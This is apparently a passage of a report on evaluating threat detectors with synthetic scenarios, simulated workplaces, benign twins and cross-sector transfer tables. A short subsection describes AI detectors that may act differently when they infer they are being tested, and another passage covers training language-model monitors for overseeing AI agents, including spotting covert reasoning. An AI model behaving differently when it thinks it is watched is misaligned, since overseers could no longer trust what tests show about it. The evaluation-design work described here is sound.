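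Templates are most useful for checking whether a detector relies on shortcuts. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks in a set of logs, but only 60% after an evaluator randomly replaces every username and address in both the benign and malicious records. The attacks still work the same way, so the detector must have relied partly on the original usernames and addresses.

### Simulating an organisation

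Insider theft leaves traces in many systems over many days, and a template for a single log can't reproduce them. Some researchers therefore simulate a whole workplace. MITRE's simulator, CyberLayer, can simulate anything from part of one network to several companies. Its network layout, firewall rules, devices, files and users can all be varied, so an evaluator can put the same attack in a new setting.

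Yu and colleagues simulated a games developer, a financial company and a medical institution, each with 20 employees played by language models. Every employee has a profile with a job, a personality and habits. One lead programmer, for instance, likes to work until about eight in the evening. The employees plan their days, hold meetings, email each other and produce documents. Each works in its own container, an isolated software environment, and the simulator records what happens there. Some are attackers, who keep doing their normal jobs while the simulator chooses a good moment for the attack. Because the simulator schedules the attacks, it can label the attack records automatically.

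The 15 kinds of attack in the simulation come from published classifications and real cases, so most of the novelty is in the settings. The simulated staff behaved differently depending on which language model played them. With GPT-4o the working day ended at 19:48 on average, and with DeepSeek V3 at 22:47, apparently because the DeepSeek agents kept revising documents without reaching agreement. An evaluator studying late-night logins would therefore get a different baseline for normal work from each model, which is a good reason to build scenarios with more than one.

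*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) gives language models much less freedom. Ordinary program code determines who did what and when, and the models write only the wording of messages and documents, so they can't change the facts. If a model also chose the facts, it could put an incident at three in the morning in a chat thread and at nine in a support ticket, and nobody could be sure which record was right. The labels go into a separate file that the detector never receives.

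The simulation covers 51 days at one company. Three employees become threats, but each works normally until a set day, which gives the evaluator a clean period for counting false alarms. Of the 2,904 records in the test, 106 belong to threats. Flynt's approach gains consistency but loses variety, since employees can do only what someone has programmed.

A simulation can also include innocent people who look guilty. In Flynt's scenario, an attacker named Jax calls a colleague, Chris. Seventeen minutes later, someone logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device and a home internet address. Chris's own phone and office connections continue as usual that day, so someone else must have logged in. All ten language models in the test connected the call to the login, but eight still judged Chris suspicious or a likely threat. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him.

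Those eight models scored an F1 of 0.80 on their final verdicts and the other two scored 1.00. The entire difference comes from their verdicts on one innocent person in one simulated company, which is too little evidence to rank the models. A test of recall alone would have missed the eight models' error, because all ten models caught both of the guilty employees included in the main scores.

### Having a language model write the case

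Language models can also invent new threats. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (Xu, Ren and Jia, 2022) describes a method for generating examples of ordinary text, such as news stories and questions sorted by topic. The examples had to resemble the existing data in style but belong to a new category. Text from an unrelated source would differ too much in style, and small edits or mixtures of existing examples would not create a new category.

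One method creates examples of new threat categories in two steps. First, a language model takes the names of the known categories and suggests related ones, and software removes any synonyms of the known categories. For a guardrail trained on malware requests and fraud, this step might produce stalking or forged documents. A second model then takes one of the new names, along with examples from the known categories to show the style, and writes an example for the new category.

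Xu and colleagues used the generated examples to train classifiers to be less confident about unfamiliar text, then tested them on real categories held out from training. This raised AUC by an average of 5.5 points over the best earlier method, but training on real examples of the missing categories helped much more. Giving the generating model the correct name of the missing category made only a slight difference, which suggests that the generated examples fell short mostly because of the writing, not the choice of categories. The generating model, GPT-J, is very small by current standards, so the gap between generated and real examples may well be smaller now.

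Some generated examples also weren't new. On one dataset, a strict training method that treated every generated example as unfamiliar cut accuracy on the known categories from 96.6% to 71.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to generated examples that resembled those categories. In a test set, such examples would inflate recall on "novel" threats, so evaluators should compare each generated case with the known families before using it.

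A language model can generate only kinds of threat that appear in its training data or that it can piece together from that data. The cases it writes may therefore be new to a small guardrail but familiar to a detector built on a similar language model. It also seems wise to use different models to write and judge the cases, since a detector might recognise the style of its own writing.

### A worked specification

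Suppose an industrial pump manufacturer wants to know whether its detector would catch an employee stealing designs by an unfamiliar route. The detector's training data includes thefts by email but none through the company's customer support system. The evaluator writes the specification before generating any records.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the detector still recognise the theft of designs when the files leave by a new route? |
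| Reference set | The detector's training data |
| New feature | The files leave as attachments to a support ticket |
| Degree of novelty | Altered variant |
| Setting | 60 employees over 40 working days |
| Subject | Dana Reyes, a design engineer, who does only ordinary work until day 23 |
| Benign twin | Reyes sends the same files by the same route to a customer who is entitled to them |
| Answer key | A separate file listing the guilty person and every record that belongs to the theft |
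| Correct detection | The detector names Reyes and cites the copying or the ticket |

A *benign twin* is a harmless case that differs from the threat only in what makes it a threat. Here, the difference is whether the recipient has a right to the drawings. The evidence trail specifies which records each version contains.

| Day | Source | Theft | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | All systems | Ordinary work | The same |
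| 21 | Customer database | A new outside contact, with no contract | A new outside contact, under a contract that covers the drawings |
| 22 | Email | The contact asks about a delivery date | The contact asks for the drawings |
| 23 | File server | Reyes copies 40 drawings | The same |
| 24 | Support system | Reyes attaches them to the contact's ticket | The same |
| 25 | Support system | The contact downloads them | The same |
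| 26–40 | All systems | Ordinary work | The same |

Both versions contain an email on day 22. If only the benign version had one, a detector could tell them apart by counting emails. The two emails should also be about the same length, and the same language model should write both. The logs should contain only fields that a real system would record. Flynt's simulator breaks this rule in the last stage of a theft, where it adds a field that points back to the day the theft began. A real file server would not provide that field.

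The answer key lists people and records because descriptions are hard to score automatically. When Flynt removed the official list of behaviours from the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 still correctly described Chris as the victim of a phone scam, but the scoring software recorded a miss because the wording didn't match.

An analyst who hasn't seen the key should then try to solve both versions. If the analyst can't use the records to tell the two versions apart, the records lack the necessary evidence, and no detector could be expected to do better.

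The evaluator also needs versions of the theft and its twin in which the files are sent by email, the familiar route. This makes four versions, and a template can produce 100 copies of each with different names, dates and drawings. Suppose the detector flags the following numbers of copies.

| Route | Thefts flagged | Benign twins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 90 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Support ticket | 84 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

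Recall fell by only six points on the new route, so a developer who tested only thefts could report that the detector caught 84% of novel attacks. The benign twins show that the detector was flagging nearly anyone who sent drawings through the support system. If it had flagged 8 of the 100 benign twins, the 84% would be good evidence that it could recognise this kind of theft by this new route.

The 100 copies would still share one plot, so results on them can't show how the detector would handle other routes. To find that out, the evaluator would need to write several more specifications, each with a different new feature, and report the results for each separately.

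## Checking synthetic scenarios against real incidents

In the pump manufacturer's scenario, the logs are complete, nothing else goes wrong during the 40 days, and the answer key identifies who is guilty. Real investigations rarely meet these conditions. To find out how much the differences matter, an evaluator can run the same detectors on synthetic scenarios and real incidents and compare the results.

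### What written scenarios leave out

Real logs have gaps. A server may delete its records after a week, or an intruder may delete them sooner. If 20 of 100 attacks left no trace in the records a detector receives, its recall can't exceed 80% except by luck. Gaps can also cause false alarms, since a strange login looks more suspicious when the record of the phone call that explains it is missing.

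Real networks also contain many harmless oddities, such as malformed data, misconfigured machines and staff who log in from an airport at 4 a.m. These mostly raise the false-positive rate, but they can also lower recall, because an operator who raises the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms will miss subtler attacks.

Investigators miss things and disagree, so some labels are wrong or disputed. Suppose they label 900 cases benign, but nine of these are unnoticed attacks. A perfect detector would flag all nine and get a false-positive rate of 1%, while an otherwise perfect detector that missed the same nine would get 0%.

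When two incidents overlap, the score depends on the rule for matching alarms to attacks. In a well-known test from 1999, an alarm counted if it named the right machine and a time within 60 seconds of the attack. If two attacks hit one machine at once, a single alarm could count as detecting both. A rule that allows only one verdict per case would instead count one of the two attacks as missed.

Finally, evidence can arrive late. In the pump scenario, the customer database shows from day 21 whether the outside contact has a contract. If a clerk entered the contract a week late, the innocent version would look much more like the theft during that week. A detector that receives all 40 days of records at once could still clear the engineer, but a live one might already have raised the alarm. Evaluators should therefore release records in the order they would have arrived and score the detector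 at several dates.

### Flaws in two standard datasets

That 1999 test was part of the largest comparison of intrusion detection systems of its time. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, ran the comparison in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force base's network. The 1999 test data contained 201 attacks of 58 kinds, 40 of them new. *Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (2000) describes the ability to detect never-before-seen attacks as the mark of a more advanced system.

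McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that nobody had shown the data to be suitable. The laboratory said its traffic resembled samples from real bases but had published almost none of the supporting statistics. It also had not checked whether the simulated background traffic caused as many false alarms as real traffic would. Researchers were likely to build systems around this data for years, so any flaw in it could affect their designs. McHugh pointed to missing evidence but did not show that the simulation had changed anyone's score.

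For *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) built a detector that "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte in the first packet of each incoming connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value not seen in training. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's internet address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation had caught 40 to 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

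The trick worked because the simulated traffic was far too regular. Mahoney and Chan compared it with traffic from a university server.

| Feature | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside addresses opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Values of the time-to-live counter | 9 | 177 |
| Values of the window-size field | 7 | 523 |
| Programs named in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| Packets with checksum errors | None found | About 0.02% |

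The real sample had four to five times as many connections and web requests, but that can't explain an 860-fold difference in addresses. The number of addresses also levelled off early in the simulation but kept growing on the real server. Because the simulation had only 29 addresses, almost any new one looked suspicious, even though new visitors are normal on a public website.

The time-to-live counter, which stops lost packets from circulating forever, revealed other attacks. In many hostile packets, the counter was one lower than in the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and background traffic on different machines. A detector that used only this counter caught 24 attacks with four false alarms.

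Mahoney and Chan then added an equal number of hours of real traffic to both the training and test data. The address detector caught no attacks, and the counter detector caught five with 43 false alarms. They also tested five serious detectors, which caught fewer attacks on the mixed traffic than on the synthetic traffic alone, but for more plausible reasons.

This is very strong evidence that the original scores were misleading, but it doesn't show what the scores would have been on a real network. The attacks were still simulated, and the real traffic came from one server. That traffic may not all have been harmless, since Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests in it by hand. The DARPA data was still in wide use when Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, found that they could easily pick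 out many of its artefacts with a general tool for studying networks.

CIC-IDS2017, the newer dataset that Zaro used, also has faults. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) found errors in how its makers had generated traffic, grouped packets into connections and labelled the results. The paper's corrections rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records, and standard classifiers then scored significantly better. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) found duplicated packets and attacks without correct labels, and correcting these also changed detectors' scores. Wrong labels usually lower a good detector's score, but they can raise the score of one that has learned the same errors from its training data. Anyone comparing two results on CIC-IDS2017 should check that both used the same version.

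### Real traffic and real work

Much malware generates thousands of domain names to find its controller, and the attacker needs to register only one of them. *The machines are watching* (Pelayo-Benedet, Rodríguez and Gañán, 2025) tested whether nine language models from 2024 could spot such names without labelled examples. Half of the 50,000 test names came from 25 malware families and half from a list of popular websites. The models classified 77.3 to 89.3% of the names correctly, but wrongly flagged 13.2 to 31.9% of the harmless ones.

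The next test used 50,000 harmless domain names that computers at the University of Zaragoza had looked up over 347 days. These are harder to classify because legitimate services, such as those that deliver web content and advertising, also use names that look random. The models wrongly flagged 11 to 24% of them.

Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues call this a substantial drop in performance, but they report its size inconsistently. In one place they give 11 to 24% as the error rate, which is no worse than the 13.2 to 31.9% on popular websites. Elsewhere they give the same range as the fall in accuracy, which would put the error rate on university traffic well above the rate on popular websites. They also changed the prompt for the university names, adding a warning about harmless addresses that look machine-made, and the models did worse without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception to the drop,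 with similar accuracy on both sets of harmless names.

Even the university data was cleaner than the traffic it came from. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues removed malformed names and any whose main domain wasn't on the list of popular websites. They kept only names they considered harmless, so the test measures false alarms but not how many malicious names the models would have missed.

Multiple-choice tests are even further from an analyst's work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites one on which GPT-4o scored 91.25% and 30 human experts averaged 72.24%. It contrasts that test with *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks come from the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts. Those tasks required GPT-4o and three other models to decide which of 488 articles deserved further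 research, gather more information, and draft parts of a report.

The models found 91 to 100% of the worthwhile articles, but only 27 to 40% of the articles they accepted were worthwhile. These figures imply there were 99 worthwhile articles, so accepting every article would have given a precision of 20%. GPT-4o, reading the full text, found all 99 but accepted 326 articles, so it would have spared the analysts only a third of their reading.

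Naming the attackers' techniques was harder, with precision from 18 to 35% and recall from 14 to 23%. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on company data that included articles sorted by analysts, but its precision in sorting full articles fell from 30% to 27%.

Palmieri and colleagues conclude that the quiz result is an artefact of the test's design, but the quiz may still have accurately measured what it tested. Recalling a fact about security and deciding whether an article is worth an analyst's time are different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. The difference between the two results is a good reason not to infer workplace performance from a quiz, but it doesn't show how much realism alone lowers a score. The models tested are also old, and current ones may do much better at both tasks.

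Some benchmarks combine real evidence with synthetic questions. For *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran real malware in an isolated environment and had a language model write 609 questions about the resulting logs. Security experts checked every question and answer. Models answered 23 to 34% correctly, but an answer counted only if the model picked every correct option from a list of up to ten, and no wrong ones. The logs show what real malware does, which a scenario writer might get wrong. But because the malware ran alone on a test machine, the logs don't include a company's ordinary activity, and a set of purely malicious samples can't be used to measure a false-positive rate.

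### When a synthetic ranking holds

An evaluator who only wants to choose between detectors can accept inflated scores if the detectors are ranked correctly. The best evidence that this can work comes from outside security. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 language models on finding places where a scientific paper and its code disagree. The test set contains 92 real errors, collected from users' complaints and published attempts to reproduce results, and another 543 that GPT-5 planted by changing the code of other projects.

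Across the 22 models, recall on planted errors and recall on real ones had a linear correlation of 0.94. But no model found more than 46.7% of the real errors, while GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted ones.

Part of that gap arises because the real errors more often involved a step in the code that the paper left out, the kind of error models found hardest to notice. Some planted errors may also have been easier to detect from the code alone. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper and supplied only the code, the leading models lost 48% of their recall on real errors but only 31% on planted ones, possibly because the planted changes often contradicted notes elsewhere in the project that still described the original code.

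The correlation is also less reliable for ranking closely matched models than for broad comparisons. It covers models that range from very weak to very strong, so it can be high even if the order at the top changes. GPT-5 did best on the planted errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini tied for first on the real ones. GPT-5 probably benefited from having written the planted errors, and leaving out the GPT-5 family raised the correlation to 0.98. Excluding any model that wrote the cases is safer. With 92 real errors, each model's score also has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking on real errors is uncertain where models are close.

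Even these real errors were relatively clear-cut. Baumgärtner and Gurevych accepted 124 by hand, then had two language models check each one against the paper and code, and settled any disagreements themselves, which left only 92. This made the labels more reliable but removed the disputed cases that a working reviewer would have to deal with.

Models don't always rank the same on real data as on synthetic data. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, trained three classifiers on synthetic course reviews to recognise topics such as workload and exam fairness. The best one had almost the same F1 on synthetic reviews (0.409) as on comments from real students (0.402). The other two swapped places, with one falling from 0.399 to 0.322 and the other rising from 0.346 to 0.360. These differences are small compared with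 the variation between training runs, so the swap may be chance. McHugh quotes a similar warning from research on finding chosen words in recorded speech, where changing the test recordings changed which technique performed best. The results became stable only after researchers had greatly enlarged the database.

### Building synthetic twins

For threat detection, the direct way to find out is to build a *synthetic twin* of each real incident. This is a synthetic scenario with the same kind of attack, setting and types of record. The comparison goes as follows:

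1. Choose the real incidents before running any detector, along with ordinary periods from the same organisations.
2. Write a specification of each incident and give it to a builder who has not seen the logs, so that the twin can't simply copy them.
3. Check that the finished twin contains what the specification asked for.
4. Run several detectors on both versions, with the same thresholds.
5. Compare their recall and false-positive rates, their ranking, and which incidents each one misses.
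6. Test whether a judge can tell the real records from the synthetic ones.
7. Add mess to the twins, one kind at a time.

The best real incidents for this check are unpublished or date from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, since a model may have read about a famous break-in but not about the new synthetic scenario matched to it. Most of the models in the SciCoQA study did worst on the most recent papers, which fits this concern.

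The check in step 3 matters most when a language model writes the records. Aperstein and Apartsin asked three people whether the text of 300 of their synthetic reviews matched its labels. The majority found the intended topic in 70% of cases, but the intended opinion of it in only 38%. The labels recorded what the researchers had asked for, which often differed from what the model wrote. A scenario with the same fault might list a theft in the answer key but contain no evidence of one.

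Comparing misses can reveal something that overall scores hide. Suppose two detectors examine 40 real incidents and their twins.

| Result | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught both versions | 24 | 26 |
| Caught only the synthetic twin | 10 | 8 |
| Caught only the real incident | 2 | 0 |
| Missed both versions | 4 | 6 |

Both detectors have a recall of 85% on the twins and 65% on the real incidents. But whenever B missed a twin, it also missed the matching real incident, so its synthetic failures point to real weaknesses. A missed six twins and 14 real incidents, and only four of those twins matched a real incident it missed. Chance would produce about two such matches, so A's synthetic failures are a poor guide to where it will fail in practice, and a developer could waste a good deal of time fixing them.

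### Telling real from synthetic

Aperstein and Apartsin had a language model classify reviews as real or synthetic. It was right 93% of the time on whole reviews but only 60% on single sentences, where guessing would score 50%. When they assembled real sentences into reviews that covered just as many topics, the model still classified them as real. It was therefore detecting something that builds up over a whole synthetic text.

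One difference they found was that too many of the generated reviews mixed praise and criticism evenly, because the generator had chosen between the two separately for each topic. A real student who likes a course tends to praise several things about it. The equivalent in a threat scenario might be an employee whose logins each look normal but over a month show no sign of holidays, deadlines or illness. A judge should therefore see whole days and weeks of records as well as single entries.

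A difference that a judge can spot may still have no effect on the results. When Aperstein and Apartsin made the opinions within each review more consistent, classifiers trained on the reviews made smaller errors on real comments, but making the combinations of topics more realistic had no effect. The only way to know which differences matter is to correct them and rerun the test.

A detector can also exploit flaws in synthetic data that a human reader would probably miss. In the DARPA traffic, a counter that was off by one was enough to give attacks away. It is therefore worth training a simple classifier on benign records only, as a second check, and looking at which features it relies on. The evaluator can then hide those features from the detector, or make them match the real data, and see whether the detector's score changes.

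### Adding the mess back

The last step helps explain any gap between the twins and the real incidents. The evaluator starts with the clean twins, adds one kind of mess, records the scores, and removes that mess before adding the next. Here are invented results for Detector A, with 200 benign periods added to measure false alarms.

| Version | Attacks caught, of 40 | Benign periods flagged, of 200 |
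|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 34 | 4 |
| Some logs removed | 29 | 5 |
| Odd but harmless behaviour added | 33 | 16 |
| Second incident added | 32 | 4 |
| Some evidence delayed | 31 | 4 |
| All four changes together | 27 | 18 |
| Real incidents and periods | 26 | 19 |

Missing logs reduce recall the most here, and odd behaviour causes nearly all the extra false alarms. The developer might keep logs for longer and train the detector on a wider range of normal work. The four separate losses in recall add up to 11 attacks, but the combined loss is only seven because the detector can miss the same attack for more than one reason.

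An evaluator can handle disputed labels without creating a new version of the records. Two analysts can label the same cases independently, and the evaluator can score the detector's verdicts against each set. If the false-positive rate is 2% with one analyst's labels and 4% with the other's, both figures belong in the results.

The evaluator should set the amount of mess before running the detectors, based on measurements of real logs such as the share of hours with no records. Otherwise the evaluator could keep adding mess until the scores matched, and the match would prove nothing. A second batch of real incidents provides a further check. Even a close match is only rough evidence with numbers this small, because the margin of error on 26 out of 40 is about 15 percentage points either way.

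### Models that recognise a test

Some detectors also act on what they find, for example by locking an account or questioning an employee. Suspiciously tidy records might affect these actions as well as the detectors' accuracy. If a model infers from the records that the company isn't real, it may act more cautiously than it would in a real deployment, or more recklessly because nobody can get hurt. A more realistic scenario reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

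An evaluator can search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test, and report its actions in those runs separately. This will miss any run where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

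## Testing transfer between sectors and tasks

A detector that does well on a bank's real incidents may fail at a power company. Holding out datasets within one field mainly changes who collected the records, but moving from finance to energy changes at least five things.

| Difference | Bank | Electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | Payments and account logins | Switch commands and voltage readings |
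| Vocabulary | A "trip" is something a customer pays for | A "trip" is a protective shutdown |
| Normal behaviour | Busy on paydays, quieter at night | The same messages repeat around the clock |
| Labelling rules | Staff label a payment as fraud after upholding a complaint | Engineers label an event as an attack after ruling out a faulty device |
| Attacker's aim | Money | Cutting off power or damaging equipment |

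A change of data format can stop a detector from running. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the example of a decision-tree detector trained on network records with 25 features, which can't accept records with 82 features from another dataset. A language model can read both formats as text, but may not be able to classify both. The paper reports fine-tuning Llama 3 on one dataset and testing it on another, and concludes that LLM-based detectors need fine-tuning on each new dataset.

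The signs that matter depend on the attacker's aim, so Alghamdi and colleagues gave their model different lists of risks for insider theft and network intrusion.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which difference between the sectors causes a drop in performance, an evaluator can start with the finance test set and change one thing at a time. One version might put the same events into the energy company's log format, and another might change only the vocabulary. To test the effect of the attacker's aim, the evaluator could replace theft with sabotage, which is possible in both sectors. Some differences are hard to isolate because actions such as opening a circuit breaker have no equivalent in a bank's payment records.

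*Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested how detectors of AI-written text perform when either the model that wrote the text or the collection it came from changes. The detectors had been trained on HC3, a collection of questions and answers. When only the writing model changed, a RoBERTa-based detector kept an AUC of 0.976 to 0.993. Changing the collection lowered performance much more. On a second collection, ELI5, a DeBERTa-based detector had an AUC of only 0.499 to 0.607, whichever model had written the text. The ELI5 texts could still be classified, since a third detector, also trained on HC3, scored 0.910 to 0.968 on them.

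### The transfer table

A drop in score between two sectors can mean that the detector transfers badly, or that the second sector is harder for any detector. A *transfer table* separates these two explanations. Each row is the domain a detector was built on, and each column is the domain it is tested on. The numbers below are invented scores out of 100.

| Built on | Tested on finance | Tested on energy | Tested on health care |
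|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 90 | 60 | 78 |
| Energy | 70 | 65 | 62 |
| Health care | 82 | 58 | 80 |

The finance detector scores 90 in finance and 60 in energy, a raw drop of 30 points. But a detector built for energy scores only 65 in energy. The *transfer loss* is the score of the detector built for the target domain minus the score of the imported detector on the same target cases. Here it is 65 − 60, or 5 points. The other 25 points reflect the difficulty of the energy cases.

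If $S_{ij}$ is the score of a detector built on domain $i$ and tested on domain $j$, then

$$\underbrace{S_{ii} - S_{ij}}_{\text{raw drop}} = \underbrace{(S_{ii} - S_{jj})}_{\text{target difficulty}} + \underbrace{(S_{jj} - S_{ij})}_{\text{transfer loss}}$$

The raw drop can also hide a large transfer loss. The energy detector's score rises from 65 to 70 when it moves to finance, but a detector built for finance scores 90, so the transfer loss is 20 points.

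For this calculation to be fair, the detectors should differ only in where their training data came from. They should have the same design and the same number of training examples, and the local detector must not have trained on the test cases. If the energy detector had a tenth as many examples, its score of 65 would be too low, and the energy sector would look harder than it is. A negative transfer loss, where the imported detector scores higher than the local one, is often a sign of this problem.

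The same comparison makes the one-at-a-time test more useful. The evaluator can train a new detector on each altered version of the finance data and check whether that detector recovers the lost points. These numbers are also invented.

| Finance data with | Original finance detector | Detector trained on that version | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Energy format | 87 | 90 | 3 |
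| Energy vocabulary | 89 | 90 | 1 |
| Energy's normal behaviour | 73 | 75 | 2 |
| Energy's labelling rules | 85 | 86 | 1 |
| An energy attacker's aim | 80 | 81 | 1 |
| All five (real energy data) | 60 | 65 | 5 |

Normal behaviour causes the largest drop, but retraining recovers only 2 of the 17 points. Collecting more informative records might help the developer more. Converting the energy logs to the bank's format would probably take little work and could recover up to 3 points. The separate losses add up to more than 5 because they overlap.

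### Transfer tables in practice

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports a full table of transfer scores between six domains, including law, finance and computer code. Its detectors look for hallucinations, which are false statements by a language model, rather than threats. For Llama 3.1, the detector built on general questions scored 0.805 in its own domain and between 0.529 and 0.876 in the other five. At least one of those five was therefore easier than the original domain, so the raw drop in score would be a misleading measure of transfer. The domains also differ in task, with free-text answers for the general questions and multiple choice for the legal ones, so the table can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the question type.

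The choice of metric can strongly affect how well a detector appears to transfer between domains. *HalluScan* (2026) set each detector's threshold in one domain and measured F1 in the others. Hallucinations made up 93% of the cases in its science domain and 2.5% in its common-sense domain. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in other such domains and 0.06 in common sense, where flagging every case would score about 0.05. The detectors may have ranked cases equally well in both kinds of domain. Reporting AUC as well as F1 helps to show whether a low score comes from a poorly set threshold or from a detector that ranks cases badly.

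*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) comes close to a matched design for threats. It fine-tuned language models to classify text from several domains, then tested them on new settings from ControlArena, a collection of tests for overseeing AI agents. Training on harmful cyber requests improved performance 75% as much as training on other ControlArena settings. For example, if an untrained model scored 60 and one trained on other ControlArena settings scored 80, the cyber-trained model would score 75, a transfer loss of 5.

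Training on IMDB film reviews also helped a surprising amount on a test of spotting covert reasoning, partly because the original model was extremely poorly calibrated on that test (its stated probabilities were far from the true ones). Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be the model learning to give usable scores. Including a row for an unrelated source, such as film reviews, is an easy way to check for this.

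A search for 2026 tests of frontier models across several sectors found none with a matched design, though one may exist.

### When the target has no detector of its own

Often nobody has built a detector for the new sector, so the table has no local score. For example, *Application of Large Language Models in the Protection of Industrial IoT Systems* (2026) tested a language model on 60 synthetic reports of incidents in office networks, industrial control networks and the zone between them. The model had to classify each incident's impact and identify how the attacker got in. It did best on office networks and worst on industrial ones.

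The paper attributes the gap to the industrial setting, where logs are sparse and specialised protocols offer fewer clues, rather than to a limitation of the model. That is plausible, but the model was compared only with a simple keyword classifier. A model trained on industrial incidents might have done much better on the same reports, and much of the gap would then be transfer loss.

An evaluator without a local detector can still estimate a lower bound on the transfer loss by labeling a few hundred target cases and training a small detector on some of them. If the small detector scores 63 on the remaining cases and the imported one scores 60, the loss is probably at least 3 points, since more local data should only help. If the small detector scores 50, the comparison provides little information about the loss. Another imported detector can also serve as the comparison, as the third detector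 did for the ELI5 texts.

Experts can supply a rough upper limit on the transfer loss. If experienced engineers score 70 on the same records, a local detector might also reach about 70, and the loss would be at most about 10. This limit doesn't hold if a local detector could beat the engineers, which is quite possible with long logs. If none of these is available, the evaluator should report the score of 60 and make no claim about the transfer loss.

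A developer who needs a working detector can combine imported detectors with a local one. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) does this for detectors of unreliable answers. It trains a local detector on the few labelled target cases and learns how much weight to give each detector's score. It learns the weights by a form of cross-validation, since the local detector would get too much weight if it were judged on the cases it was trained on. Because the combined detector uses labels from the target, its performance is not evidence of transfer without local examples.

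### Does training in the sector help?

If training on a sector's own material helps a lot, a general model has a large transfer loss in that sector. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested the effect of such training for 5G mobile networks. They compared four general Llama models with four related models further trained on telecommunications or security material. Each model had to sort threats into six categories, such as spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and denial of service, and a threat could belong to several. They tested 52 combinations of model, prompt and method of generating answers.

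The main score was F1 multiplied by the share of valid answers. This table shows the results when the prompt included worked examples and the model always output its most probable next word. A chat template is the standard markup placed around a message to a chat model.

| Extra training | Model size | Chat template | General model | Domain-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 8 billion | No | 55.6% | 53.3% |
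| Telecommunications | 3 billion | No | 28.1% | 52.4% |
| Telecommunications | 1 billion | No | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| Security | 8 billion | Yes | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| Security | 8 billion | No | 68.8% | 49.0% |

Using or omitting the template was enough to reverse the result for the security model. The domain-trained model did better in seven of the 20 pairs in the full results that used the same prompt format and generation method. Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that domain training alone does not consistently improve performance.

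The test is too small to show much more. The researchers chose only six threats so that they could check every answer by hand. That makes 36 yes-or-no decisions, 14 of which should be yes. Changing one decision would move the best score by 2 to 4 points. Putting every threat in every category would give an F1 of 56%, and only eight of the 52 configurations beat that. When nearly all the models do this badly, a small difference between general and domain-trained ones doesn't show that general models transfer well.

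Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, found more consistent gains. They built CyberPal 2.0, a set of four cybersecurity models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and compared each with a general model from the same family. One test gave the models a threat report and asked them to pick the attacker's technique from a list. All four CyberPal models scored higher, with gains ranging from 2.75 points for the largest (76.75% to 79.50%) to 8.75 points for the smallest (74.00% to 82.75%).

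The type of training may explain the difference from the 5G study. The 5G models were trained on large amounts of specialist text, whereas CyberPal was trained on questions and worked answers covering 105 security tasks, many of which had their own expert-approved format. In an experiment with the smallest model, the full training data raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 7.5 points. Replacing the task-specific formats with general ones cut the gain to 4.9 points.

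The gain also depended heavily on the task, which a single transfer loss for "security" would hide. The CyberPal models beat their general counterparts by 15.5 to 31.2 points at matching a recorded flaw to its underlying type of weakness. On CyberMetric, a test of general security knowledge, the difference ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 1.4.

It is less clear whether the gains on threat reports would hold for unseen reports. Levi and colleagues took the test reports from public references in MITRE's catalogue of attack campaigns. CyberPal's training data also came largely from public security sources, and its training examples could have reports on hacking groups attached as evidence. Some test reports may therefore have been in its training data, and the general models may also have been trained on some of them.

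### Substations and sensor readings

A model that knows a sector's standards may still struggle to work with its systems. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) gave five language models 81 tasks set in digital electrical substations, which involved reading configuration files, analysing recorded network traffic, or operating simulated equipment. Three of the five scored close to 100% on listing what a substation contained. They knew the terms and formats of the relevant international standard, but struggled to change the state of live equipment. A typical mistake was trying to write a value to a field that only reports a status.

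Special tools for the substation protocols raised the overall success rate from 58.1% to 77.8%. The tasks and models stayed the same, so this is good evidence that much of the difficulty came from the interface rather than a lack of knowledge.

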